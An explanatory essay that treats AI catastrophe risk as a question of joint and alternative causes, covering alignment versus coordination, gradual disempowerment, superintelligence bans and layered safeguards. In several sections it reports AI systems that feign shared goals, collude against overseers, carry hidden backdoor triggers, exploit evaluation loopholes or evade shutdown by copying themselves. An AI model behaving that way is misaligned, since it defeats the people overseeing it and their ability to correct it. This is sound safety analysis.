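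These figures could describe a system that makes a million important decisions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously wrong. Such a system would make 100 serious errors on average, and the chance that it makes none is Critch's tiny number. Whether these errors lead to disaster depends on how many of them somebody notices and reverses. The table is based on the assumption that a single uncorrected error is enough to cause the harm.

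| Chance of a serious error per decision | Errors reversed in time | Average number left uncorrected | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | none | 100 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | none | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

The average number of uncorrected errors is the number of decisions, times the error rate, times the share of errors that nobody corrects. Cutting the error rate to a thousandth therefore reduces that average as much as correcting 999 of every 1,000 errors. The harm requires both an error rate above zero and imperfect correction, so the two are joint causes, even though each is now a matter of degree.

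In Critch's story, competition leads boards to cut the check-ins through which they would find errors, so it raises the standard of alignment that a company needs. The same system may be safe with weekly reviews but dangerous with none. "Alignment would be enough" is an incomplete claim until the speaker says how much alignment, and the amount depends on how well the parties coordinate. This also explains how Critch could agree with Shah that near-perfect alignment would prevent the failure in the story. He expected companies to deploy a system once it was reliable enough to give its owners an advantage, rather than aim for near-perfection.

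Christiano accepted treating alignment as a quantity, but denied that the systems in the story were anywhere near 0.9999. He said they could do something much better for their owners and knew it, but didn't care. This is a good objection to the story but a weaker one to the arithmetic, which doesn't depend on why the errors happen.

The assumptions behind the arithmetic are easier to challenge. A system that really tries to help might notice and correct its own mistakes, so that small imperfections shrink instead of piling up. Critch considered this but doubted that systems would reliably correct themselves. Errors are also unlikely to be independent if thousands of companies use copies of the same system. Many copies would then go wrong together, which makes a long run without errors more likely but any failure much worse.

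Another commenter imagined two systems that each give a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to controlling resources. Each would accept a loss of one unit of human welfare to gain more than nine units of control. If competition between the two systems led to enough of these trades, they could make the Earth uninhabitable while each remained, by its weights, 90 per cent aligned. The commenter suggested that a system trained to do what people would approve of, rather than to maximise such a formula, would refuse the trades because people would not approve of the outcome.

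Another participant suspected that the dispute depended on how much work check-ins take. If a small team can fix a system in a couple of days, it seems reasonable to call the system slightly misaligned and to blame competition when a board skips the work. If the fix takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, then the system was badly misaligned all along. Nobody knows yet which will be true of systems that can run a company.

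### Newer arguments that alignment is not enough

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, shop and protest, and partly because these institutions have always needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, institutions will need people less, and people will lose much of the influence that came from being needed. The paper compares this with states that rely on oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. Losses in one area can also speed up losses in another, for instance when automated companies use their wealth to influence laws and the media. The paper concludes that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent a permanent loss of human influence.

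That conclusion concerns a slightly different harm from the one Shulman and Christiano discussed, so it may not contradict theirs. They were discussing extinction through the production web. Kulveit and his colleagues count permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe even if people survive, though they think it could lead to extinction. Alignment might prevent most of the extinctions but a much smaller share of the disempowerment.

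Defenders of alignment can still reply that someone with a loyal and very capable adviser would hear about the danger while they still had the votes and property to act on it. Christiano had also given a quantitative reason to doubt that competition would squeeze such people out. Suppose most of the economy reinvests 99 per cent of its income, and someone who cares about human welfare reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the reinvestment rate, the fall is only about 31 per cent.

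The result depends heavily on how much people need to spend. Christiano put today's global savings rate at about 25 per cent. In the same simple model, a person who kept reinvesting only that much would end up with about a thousandth of their original share, but would still be about ten times richer because the economy had grown so much. Their survival would depend on whether the owners of the other 99.9 per cent respected their property and left them enough land, water and air. Christiano acknowledged that insecure property rights and war were more obvious dangers than slow competition.

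The reply also assumes that the people who receive the warning want to prevent what it describes. The rulers of an oil state are not worse off for ignoring their citizens. Similarly, if a small group owned most of the AI systems, and those systems loyally helped it to do without everyone else, the systems would be aligned with their owners. There need not be a coordination failure either. A coordination failure is an outcome that *all* the parties think is worse than one they could have agreed on, and here the owners would be getting what they wanted. Disempowerment could therefore happen without M or K, so "alignment or coordination?" is too narrow a question for this harm.

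In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI. A *decisive* risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* risk builds up through many smaller harms, including manipulation, security failures, surveillance, loss of trust and economic disruption. Together these harms weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

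The drops of poison in the coffee have a similar structure. If any three of five such harms could make society collapse, it might still collapse after one or two of the five were prevented. Alignment would not remove them all, because some governments want their systems to spy on citizens and some groups want theirs to spread propaganda.

The comparison fails if society recovers between shocks. People rebuild trust, repair networks and find new jobs, so the harms add up only if they arrive faster than people can deal with them. Kasirzadeh gives a scenario in which they do, which shows that harms can accumulate but not how likely that is. Aligned systems could also speed up the repairs, but the people doing the damage could use them too, and the systems' alignment would not determine whether the repairs or the damage came faster.

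## Human failings and the decision not to build superintelligence

Several harms on Kasirzadeh's list come from people using AI exactly as they intend, for instance to spy on citizens. Some commentators conclude that human failings are the real danger and that there is little point in worrying about machines taking over. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) turn such comments from the press and expert statements into an explicit argument, which they call the argument from human frailty. They do the same with another popular argument, that people will have many opportunities to stop a dangerous AI. They don't claim that any one critic holds either argument in full. By existential risk they mainly mean the risk of human extinction.

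Frailty here covers the ordinary limits of human beings, such as tiredness, ignorance, bias, selfishness and recklessness. Organisations have their own versions. A company may be careless about the data it trains a system on, and a regulator may put its own interests first. The argument has five steps:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce that risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
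3. People can therefore reduce the risk in that way.
4. They have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

The conclusion is that there is little need. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, so a critic has to reject one of the other four steps.

Step 5 contains the one-fix mistake. Controlling mosquitoes prevents yellow fever and is worth doing anyway because the same insects spread dengue, but that doesn't make the yellow fever vaccine unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues make much the same objection to step 5. A defender would have to explain why people should not work on both and, if the reason is cost, show that the cost is too high.

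### When every failure counts as frailty

Step 1 is true of many dangers. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to plan an attack, for example, the terrorist's malice is one of the causes. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that it is true of all dangers. Separate groups of researchers could each behave responsibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. AI systems may also do part of the research themselves, so that no person makes the crucial decision. If frailty is necessary for some routes to extinction but not for others, reducing it will not prevent the others.

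A defender can answer that these cases involve frailty too, because somebody should have checked what the combined results could do, and somebody was careless to leave so much of the research to machines. Swoboda and colleagues grant that these answers have merit. But a defender who answers every counterexample this way ends up attributing all harm from any technology to human frailty, as long as one traces the decisions back far enough. Step 1 is then trivially true and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

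Their definition makes this hard to avoid, because it counts limited knowledge and imperfect reasoning as frailties. People who foresaw everything and always acted on what they foresaw would have very few accidents. In this sense, frailty was a cause of the miscalibrated sensor, the software that relied on it and the missing bolts. An investigator could correctly have given "human frailty" as the cause of all three 737 MAX accidents, but Boeing would have learned nothing from the report.

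Mackie's answer about yellow fever suggests a repair. Just as one can identify the virus without mentioning the disease, a defender should be able to specify which failings matter without waiting to see which ones lead to catastrophe. They might include launching a system that has failed a safety test, or giving an untested system control of a power grid. With such a list, step 1 becomes a claim that could be false, because a system might pass every test anyone knew how to run and still be dangerous. Writing a good list also requires working out how a takeover could happen, which is the research dismissed in step 5.

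### A necessary cause that nobody can remove

Gravity is a necessary condition of every fatal fall from a roof. Builders can't remove it, so they put up guard rails and wear harnesses. Human frailty may also be a necessary condition of harm that people can't remove and have to guard against. Swoboda and colleagues cite arguments that people are physically and mentally unable to monitor very advanced AI. They also point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two prominent AI researchers, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. It is therefore doubtful that people can identify all the failings that matter, let alone cure them.

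A further problem with step 2 is that eliminating a necessary cause prevents the harm, but only reducing it may achieve very little. Suppose that ten companies could each launch a dangerous system, that one reckless launch is enough for a catastrophe, and that each company independently has a 50 per cent chance of being reckless. The chance of at least one reckless launch is 99.9 per cent. Halving the chance at every company lowers it only to 94 per cent. To bring the total below 10 per cent, each company's chance would have to fall to about 1 per cent.

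Other technologies have usually allowed people to learn from their mistakes. Regulators corrected the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, for example. But Swoboda and colleagues note that a superintelligence, if it is dangerous, may leave people no chance to correct their mistake.

The defenders' best reply is that nobody needs to cure human frailty. Flying became very safe even though pilots and engineers remained fallible, because airlines and regulators introduced checklists, independent inspections and designs that tolerate mistakes. Similar rules for AI would reduce the harm from today's systems, so they would be useful even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. They might also block most routes to extinction, even if step 1 is not true of every route. This is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't support step 5. Many researchers who study AI takeover are also trying to design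 systems that stay safe when their operators make mistakes.

### Opportunities that people may not take

The psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed the threat of an all-powerful, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" with the advice "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues treat this as the shortest version of the checkpoints argument, which has three premises:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
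2. The checkpoints include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

It concludes that people are able to prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

Other writers emphasise the later checkpoints. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve people because it would depend on them for energy and computer chips, as people depend on plants for oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of malicious use.

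If a failure at every checkpoint is necessary for the harm, one success is enough to prevent it. But Swoboda and colleagues doubt that failures at the later checkpoints are necessary. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Such a system could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack into a weapons facility, and leave copies of itself in many places. If people refused to give it weapons, it could still cause the harm in another way.

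This reply assumes a lot about a machine that nobody has built. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that high cognitive performance alone does not establish existential danger, because what a system can do also depends on its resources, permissions and the tools it can access. The later checkpoints are therefore more useful against a system that is only somewhat more capable than people.

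An off switch has practical limits even then. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, operators have to detect the danger, find every running copy, have the authority to stop them all, and have some other way to keep essential services going. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. Writing for PoliticsHome, Sobel called the power necessary but acknowledged its limits, and said the deeper problem was what to do about superintelligence itself.

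Pinker's remaining checkpoint is the decision whether to build the machine. Here the condition is certainly necessary, since a superintelligence that nobody builds can't harm anyone. But people will use this opportunity only if they recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and everyone who could build it holds back. Swoboda and colleagues think both are doubtful. AI models have gained abilities that their developers didn't predict, and the tools for examining how a model works can produce plausible but misleading results.

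Holding back is difficult because each company faces its own pressure to continue. Amadori argues in *The Three Filters* that cutting one more corner can always look rational, since it gives a competitive advantage and probably won't be the step that causes a catastrophe. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Companies can evidently stop for a while, but a short delay at one company is much less than every company deciding not to build superintelligence.

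The premises of the checkpoints argument support only the conclusion that people *can* prevent the harm. The insulation workers in the 1979 study could have refused every cigarette, but most of those whose habits the researchers knew had smoked. Several checkpoints help less than they seem to if people miss them all for the same reason. If five checkpoints each had an independent 50 per cent chance of stopping the harm, it would get past all five about 3 per cent of the time. If competition causes either all five to fail or none, with equal probability, the harm would get past them 50 per cent of the time.

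### From a pause to a ban

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth, and they call on governments to impose an international halt. Their title presents building it as sufficient for extinction but not as necessary, so it doesn't imply that everyone will live if nobody builds it.

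The claim is also limited to superintelligence built "with methods like today's." If better methods could make a superintelligence safe, then building it and lacking those methods are joint causes of extinction, and a halt removes only the first. People disagree about how close today's methods come to making it safe. Christiano has argued that training an AI is more like breeding animals than like natural selection, because developers can choose what to select for. He thought people carefully bred for friendliness would probably be friendly, though the process might break down at abilities far beyond ours. A defender of the book replied that breeders control only the traits they check. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't tell orange from green, and developers may have similar blind spots. If Christiano is right, building a superintelligence is not sufficient for extinction,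 though it could still be very dangerous.

On 29 January 2026, the House of Lords debated whether the British government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence (Hansard, 2026). ControlAI, a campaign group, then drafted a UK law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence and restrict the technologies that lead up to one. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the measure as a first step towards an international agreement. Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

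In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban the same month in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Both the Senate and House versions went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and neither has become law. Sanders intends to revive the legislation when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

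Amodei wants to slow AI development instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on 30 November 2026 he proposed independent safety tests, government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Casar replied that the law must ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

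### Defining superintelligence by the harm it could do

A ban has to define what it forbids, and some definitions refer to the harm. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the British shutdown amendment defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Sanders and Casar's definition covers any system that either matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

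Under the second part, the claim that "no AI will disempower humanity by its own plan unless somebody builds a superintelligence" is true by definition. If a fairly ordinary system turned out to be able to disempower humanity this way, it would count as a superintelligence. The claim is therefore no reason to expect that banning any particular kind of machine would be enough.

The definition may still make sense as law. Legislators can define an explosive by what it can do, because a chemist can test a small sample before anyone gets hurt. A dangerous ability is different from the harm it could cause, so inspectors could look for it in advance. But no one knows how to test safely and reliably whether a system could disempower humanity.

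The first part of the definition avoids this problem, since inspectors can compare a system with people without mentioning any harm. But it covers much more than Bostrom's definition, because a system that merely matched people across a broad range of tasks would count. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide at what point improvement over a broad enough range becomes unacceptable.

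The pause in the House bill uses a simpler test, generally applying to systems whose training takes at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The head of the new department would adjust that figure every year. Regulators can count operations, but a more efficient method might produce a dangerous system with fewer. Easily enforced definitions like this one will miss some dangerous systems and catch some harmless ones, but definitions that follow the harm closely are difficult to enforce.

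### Harms that need no superintelligence

A worldwide ban on superintelligence, if it held, would block every route to extinction that involves one. Those routes might account for most of the extinction risk, but they don't account for most of the harm that AI can do, as the table shows.

| Harm | Does it need a superintelligence? | Effect of a ban that held |
|---|---|---|
| A system far more capable than people takes over | yes | prevents it |
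| Someone uses AI to design a biological or chemical weapon | no | little |
| A malfunction in automated defences starts a nuclear war | no | little |
| Many organisations use the same model and it fails everywhere at once | no | little |
| Institutions gradually stop needing people | probably not | may slow it down |

Some evidence already supports the second row. Swoboda and colleagues describe how researchers easily repurposed a drug-design system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than known chemical weapons. For the fourth row, Sienicki and Sienicki explain that organisations that share a model can all make the same error, and that a system can have an important role without outperforming people at everything.

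But they add that none of this shows that current or moderately capable systems could cause extinction or another permanent catastrophe. Anyone who claims that such systems could do so has to explain why safeguards would fail and why survivors couldn't recover. A supporter of a ban can therefore reply that the other rows mostly list harms that humanity would survive. That defence is reasonable if "the harm" means extinction, but poor if it means all serious harm from AI.

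The American bill would ban superintelligence, and its new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from advanced systems, such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks or resist shutdown. Sanders and Casar have in effect proposed several fixes in a single bill.

### Imperfect enforcement and delay

Each country or company that could build a superintelligence could cause the harm on its own, so a ban in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to do so. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that Britain should prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition to prohibit it everywhere, because no state can solve the problem alone. The American bill would make international agreements and export controls part of US policy. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* suggests that preventing development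 abroad could be one of the bill's biggest challenges.

A national ban could still achieve a lot if the country was home to the leading companies, since it would stop the projects closest to success. But critics such as Amodei worry that the builders who ignored a ban might be less careful than those who obeyed it. A ban could therefore make superintelligence less likely to be built, but more dangerous if someone did build it.

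Even a worldwide ban would probably leave some chance that somebody evades it. The next table uses invented figures for the chance that someone builds a superintelligence in a given year, and assumes this chance never changes.

| Enforcement | Chance per year | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 20% | 89% | 99.9% | practically 100% |
| Leaky ban | 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
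| Strict ban | 0.2% | 2% | 6% | 18% |

The leaky ban prevents most of the danger over ten years, but over a century it mainly postpones the danger. Whether the ban counts as removing the harm or delaying it depends on what period the description of the harm covers.

A delay reduces the eventual risk only if something else improves in the meantime. Suppose a superintelligence would have a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone if someone built it today. With no ban, somebody almost certainly builds one, and the risk is about 90 per cent. Now suppose the leaky ban lasts 30 years, and by the end of it researchers have found methods that cut the chance to 10 per cent. Somebody then builds one with those methods. The total risk is about 46 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from builders who broke the ban. If the researchers had found nothing in those 30 years, the risk would still be 90 per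 cent.

The same applies to shorter delays. Waiting 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor achieves little unless evaluators use the time to test the model and someone has the power to act on what they find.

### Is coordination necessary and sufficient?

In one online discussion of AI risk, a participant claimed that strong global coordination is both necessary and sufficient for safety, whereas technical work on safe AI may be neither. On this view, catastrophe happens if and only if coordination fails. This is the counterpart of Christiano's claim about alignment in the production web debate, if that claim is read literally.

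An opponent argued that coordination isn't necessary, because one leading company might build a sufficiently aligned system without a global agreement. The opponent also argued that coordination isn't sufficient without alignment, because nobody could realistically get the world to agree never to build advanced AI.

The first participant argued that coordination was necessary because alignment might not be enough, since existing institutions are not designed for superintelligent actors. The opponent answered that this is weaker than what people usually mean by "necessary". Doubting that alignment is enough is a reason to work on coordination, but it doesn't show that every route to safety requires it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* raises a similar doubt about whether people could survive indefinitely alongside even a few human-controlled superintelligent systems without new ways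 to coordinate.

The opponent's case against sufficiency also has a gap. If an agreement never to build advanced AI would prevent extinction, then coordination that strong is sufficient, however unlikely. The first participant admitted that such an agreement was unlikely and suggested "never build it" as a fallback while researchers worked on safety.

The answer also depends on what counts as harm. The opponent raised the view that never building advanced AI would itself be an existential catastrophe because so much value would be lost, and the first participant largely agreed. If that view is right, a good outcome requires solving the technical problem, because there is no other way to get the benefits safely. Solving it may not be necessary if the only goal is for humanity to survive.

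A participant in another discussion asked whether people need both alignment and governance, since either one would mostly be enough. They argued that a competent world government could prevent anyone from building superintelligence, and that researchers with a complete technical solution would probably use it well. Someone objected that this relies on whoever controls the system turning down almost unlimited power. Someone else accepted that a perfect version of either would perhaps be enough, but expected people to have to manage with poor versions of both. The first participant agreed that in practice people should pursue both.

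### When "and" becomes "or"

These discussions are hard to follow partly because some people talk about what safety requires and others about what harm requires. Under De Morgan's law in logic, switching between the two turns "and" into "or", and vice versa.

| Alignment | Governance | If either is enough for safety | If safety needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | safe | safe |
| succeeds | fails | safe | harm |
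| fails | succeeds | safe | harm |
| fails | fails | harm | harm |

If either alignment or governance is enough for safety, the harm occurs only when both fail. The two failures are then joint causes, and fixing either one would prevent the harm. If safety needs both, either failure is enough to cause the harm. The failures are then alternative routes to it, and when both are present, fixing only one would not prevent it. "We need both alignment and governance" therefore means that each failure can cause the harm alone, though it may sound like a claim that the two causes work together.

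The chance of safety depends heavily on whether one successful effort is enough or every effort must succeed. Suppose there are three efforts, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of success. The chance of safety is about 94 per cent if any one of them is enough, but only about 22 per cent if all three must succeed.

*Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* sets out a model between these extremes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks, and the model assumes that deploying an unaligned AGI would almost certainly kill everyone. The three pillars are technical alignment, careful deployment decisions, and coordination between the organisations that could deploy AGI. As a rough guide, humanity needs 100 "pillar points" in total, which could come evenly from the three pillars (33, 33 and 34) or mostly from one (90,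 5 and 5). It generally needs at least a few points from each, because even a cheap and easy technical solution does nothing until the leading developers adopt it.

In one of the post's scenarios, a failure of coordination wastes progress on alignment. Google DeepMind has a large alignment team and has almost finished a safe system when it receives false information that Microsoft is about to deploy its own. DeepMind's chief executive thinks DeepMind's system is more likely to turn out well, so he deploys it too early, and everyone dies. In another scenario, the leading companies form a careful coalition, the US government breaks it up under antitrust law, and one former member rushes ahead because it fears the others.

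Strong success on one pillar can make up for major weaknesses in the others. In a more hopeful scenario, researchers find a complete solution to alignment and send it to every laboratory in the world. Although competition is intense and leadership is poor, the companies use the solution because they can see that it works.

If we take the points literally, a single fix can be valuable without changing the outcome. Suppose a world has 60 points and two projects would add 20 each. Either project alone would leave humanity 20 short, but both together would be enough, like the two firebreaks in *Kingston*.

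The pillars also affect one another, which is why the post warns against multiplying three separate chances of success. Learning to read an AI system's intentions reliably might be worth 60 points for alignment and, with little extra effort, another 60 for deployment, because executives could see which systems were safe to release. But if nobody can tell whether a system is aligned, executives can't make good decisions about deploying it, and governments have less evidence on which to base an agreement.

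## One dependable alignment technique, or several layers

Researchers are working on many techniques for the technical pillar, and developers have to decide how much to rely on any one of them. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) call the search for one extremely dependable technique the "unitary model of AI safety". They argue instead for defence in depth, which means using several protections so that people stay safe even if some fail.

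Safety specialists often explain defence in depth with the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only when holes in all the slices line up. In a fault tree, the failures of the slices would sit under an AND gate as joint causes of the accident, so a single slice without holes would be enough to prevent it. The unitary model is therefore logically sound, but it requires a technique that practically never fails, and people disagree about whether anyone can build one.

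Dung and Mai doubt that any single alignment technique will be dependable enough, because catastrophic risks require extremely high reliability and present techniques fall well short. They cite work by Hubinger and colleagues on a language model with a hidden bad behaviour that appeared only in response to a particular trigger. Several standard safety-training methods, even used together, could fail to remove that behaviour. Dung and Mai add that every technique depends on people who write code and on machines that can break down.

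Other industries already use several layers of protection. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) gives examples from aviation, chemical plants, biosecurity and the design of nuclear weapons. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends the Swiss cheese model to AI developers. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) advises against relying on any single line of defence.

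Dung and Mai compare a single technique that fails 1 per cent of the time with ten layered techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. The ten together leave a risk of one in 10 billion, provided that their failures are independent and any one working technique is enough. But if all ten always fail together, the risk is 10 per cent, ten times that of the single technique. The single technique is already safer if some condition that defeats all ten arises more than 1 per cent of the time.

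### Which techniques fail together

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model rates the answers, using rules that people wrote. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system in the hope that the system will become better at the task than its supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner.

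In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems, trains a better system on the combined results, and repeats the process. Scientist AI is a design for a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals.

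Dung and Mai then ask how each technique would fare under seven conditions. They call a condition a failure mode of a technique if the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under it.

- Cost: safety costs so much, usually in performance, that developers will not or cannot pay for it. AI of the standard of 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, for example, but nobody will agree to build nothing better.
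- Leaps: AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly.
- Deception: early in training, systems start pretending to share people's goals.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another work together against people.
- Spread: training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Checking: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
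- Generalisation: a system behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | Cost | Leaps | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | may fail | may fail | – | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| AI feedback | – | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Weak-to-strong | – | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
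| Debate | unclear | may fail | – | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Representation engineering | – | – | may fail | – | – | – | may fail |
| Iterated amplification | may fail | – | – | – | – | – | may fail |
| Scientist AI | may fail | unclear | – | unclear | – | – | – |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap because they fit the way companies already train their models. They also share five failure modes, so a company that used all three could see them all fail for the same reason. Debate and representation engineering share only one, the problem of generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

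Cost differs from the other conditions because it keeps companies from adding a slice at all, rather than making a hole in one. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few failure modes in theory, but a company that fears falling behind its rivals would probably use neither. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects, which face less commercial pressure, could develop them.

They call their analysis exploratory, and the table is only a rough guide. It is inconsistent with their text in places. In the text, they count very high capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table has a question mark there. They also warn that systems working on parts of a task in iterated amplification might deceive people or collude, but the table marks the technique as having neither problem. The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is, and five shared conditions that hardly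 ever arise would matter less than one that arises often.

Two techniques with the same failure mode also won't necessarily fail at the same time, because a failure mode only gives each of them a chance of failing. Dung and Mai have identified places where failures could coincide, but nobody has measured how often they do. Their advice is still reasonable: a mediocre technique that fails for unusual reasons can be worth more to a developer than a better one that fails whenever the existing techniques do.

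### Three layers and one shared condition

Suppose a company has three safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time, and that any one of them is enough to prevent a catastrophe. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures come from one condition that defeats all three and arises 5 per cent of the time. In the other 95 per cent of cases, each safeguard fails independently with probability *q*. Each safeguard still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, so 0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, and *q* is about 5.3 per cent. The chance that all three fail is 0.05 + 0.95*q*³, or about 5 per cent. Removing the shared condition reduces that chance to *q*³, or about 0.015 per cent.

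| Safeguards | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Three layers that fail independently | 0.1% |
| Three layers with the shared condition | 5.01% |
| Ten layers with the same shared condition | 5.00% |
| Three layers with the shared condition, and a fourth that it does not affect | 0.50% |
| Three layers after someone removes the shared condition | 0.015% |

Adding seven more layers of the same kind barely reduces the risk, whereas adding one layer of a different kind that also fails 10 per cent of the time cuts it to a tenth. Removing the shared condition cuts the risk by 99.7 per cent.

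This is the best case for a one-fix claim. The harm has two minimal sufficient sets of causes. One contains only the shared condition, and the other contains a separate fault in each of the three safeguards. Removing the shared condition leaves the second set intact, so "without this condition there would be no catastrophe" is strictly false. But three separate faults coincide so rarely that removing the condition would eliminate almost all of the risk.

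The company could easily miss the shared condition if it tested each safeguard separately, because each would fail 10 per cent of the time whether or not the condition existed. To detect it, the company would have to test the safeguards together. If the failures were independent, a second safeguard would fail in 10 per cent of the cases where the first one did, but with the shared condition it would fail in about 53 per cent.

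The result also holds only if there is no other shared condition. If another one arises 1 per cent of the time and defeats all three safeguards, fixing the 5 per cent problem leaves a risk of about 1 per cent, not 0.015 per cent. Even if the 5 per cent problem is the only shared condition, a partial fix that halves how often it arises only roughly halves the risk.

Tests may be a source of shared failures. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. If a company relies on such tests to approve all its safeguards, one misleading set of results could hide a weakness in every layer.

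### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose removing a property that they think most loss-of-control risks share. They argue that an AI system can be a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, which lets it acquire and use knowledge; affordances, which are ways to act on the world; and goal-directedness, which is a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing.

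The three properties are joint causes. The group concludes that eliminating any one of them would be "sufficient to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk". Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, because that makes it useful, but would have no goals and could only report probabilities. Removing one property should be enough on this account, but the group restricts two because agency comes in degrees and safety requires redundancy, so even this proposal has more than one layer.

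The design has two parts. A "world model" produces theories that could explain the data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An "inference machine" answers questions by averaging the predictions of all the plausible theories, so that it doesn't become overconfident by settling on one. If the training data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system should learn that somebody wrote it, and estimate separately whether it is true. The system would also keep no memory between questions, so that it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next.

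Such a system could check the work of riskier ones. If another AI proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

Bengio and colleagues call the design "safe by design" and argue that people could enjoy many of AI's benefits without extreme risks. But they intend it to prevent accidental loss of control, and say that preventing misuse will take further measures. For example, someone could ask the system how to make a weapon, or turn it into an agent with a program that repeatedly asks what an agent would do and then does it. They say that dealing with these dangers requires laws and international treaties as well as technical solutions.

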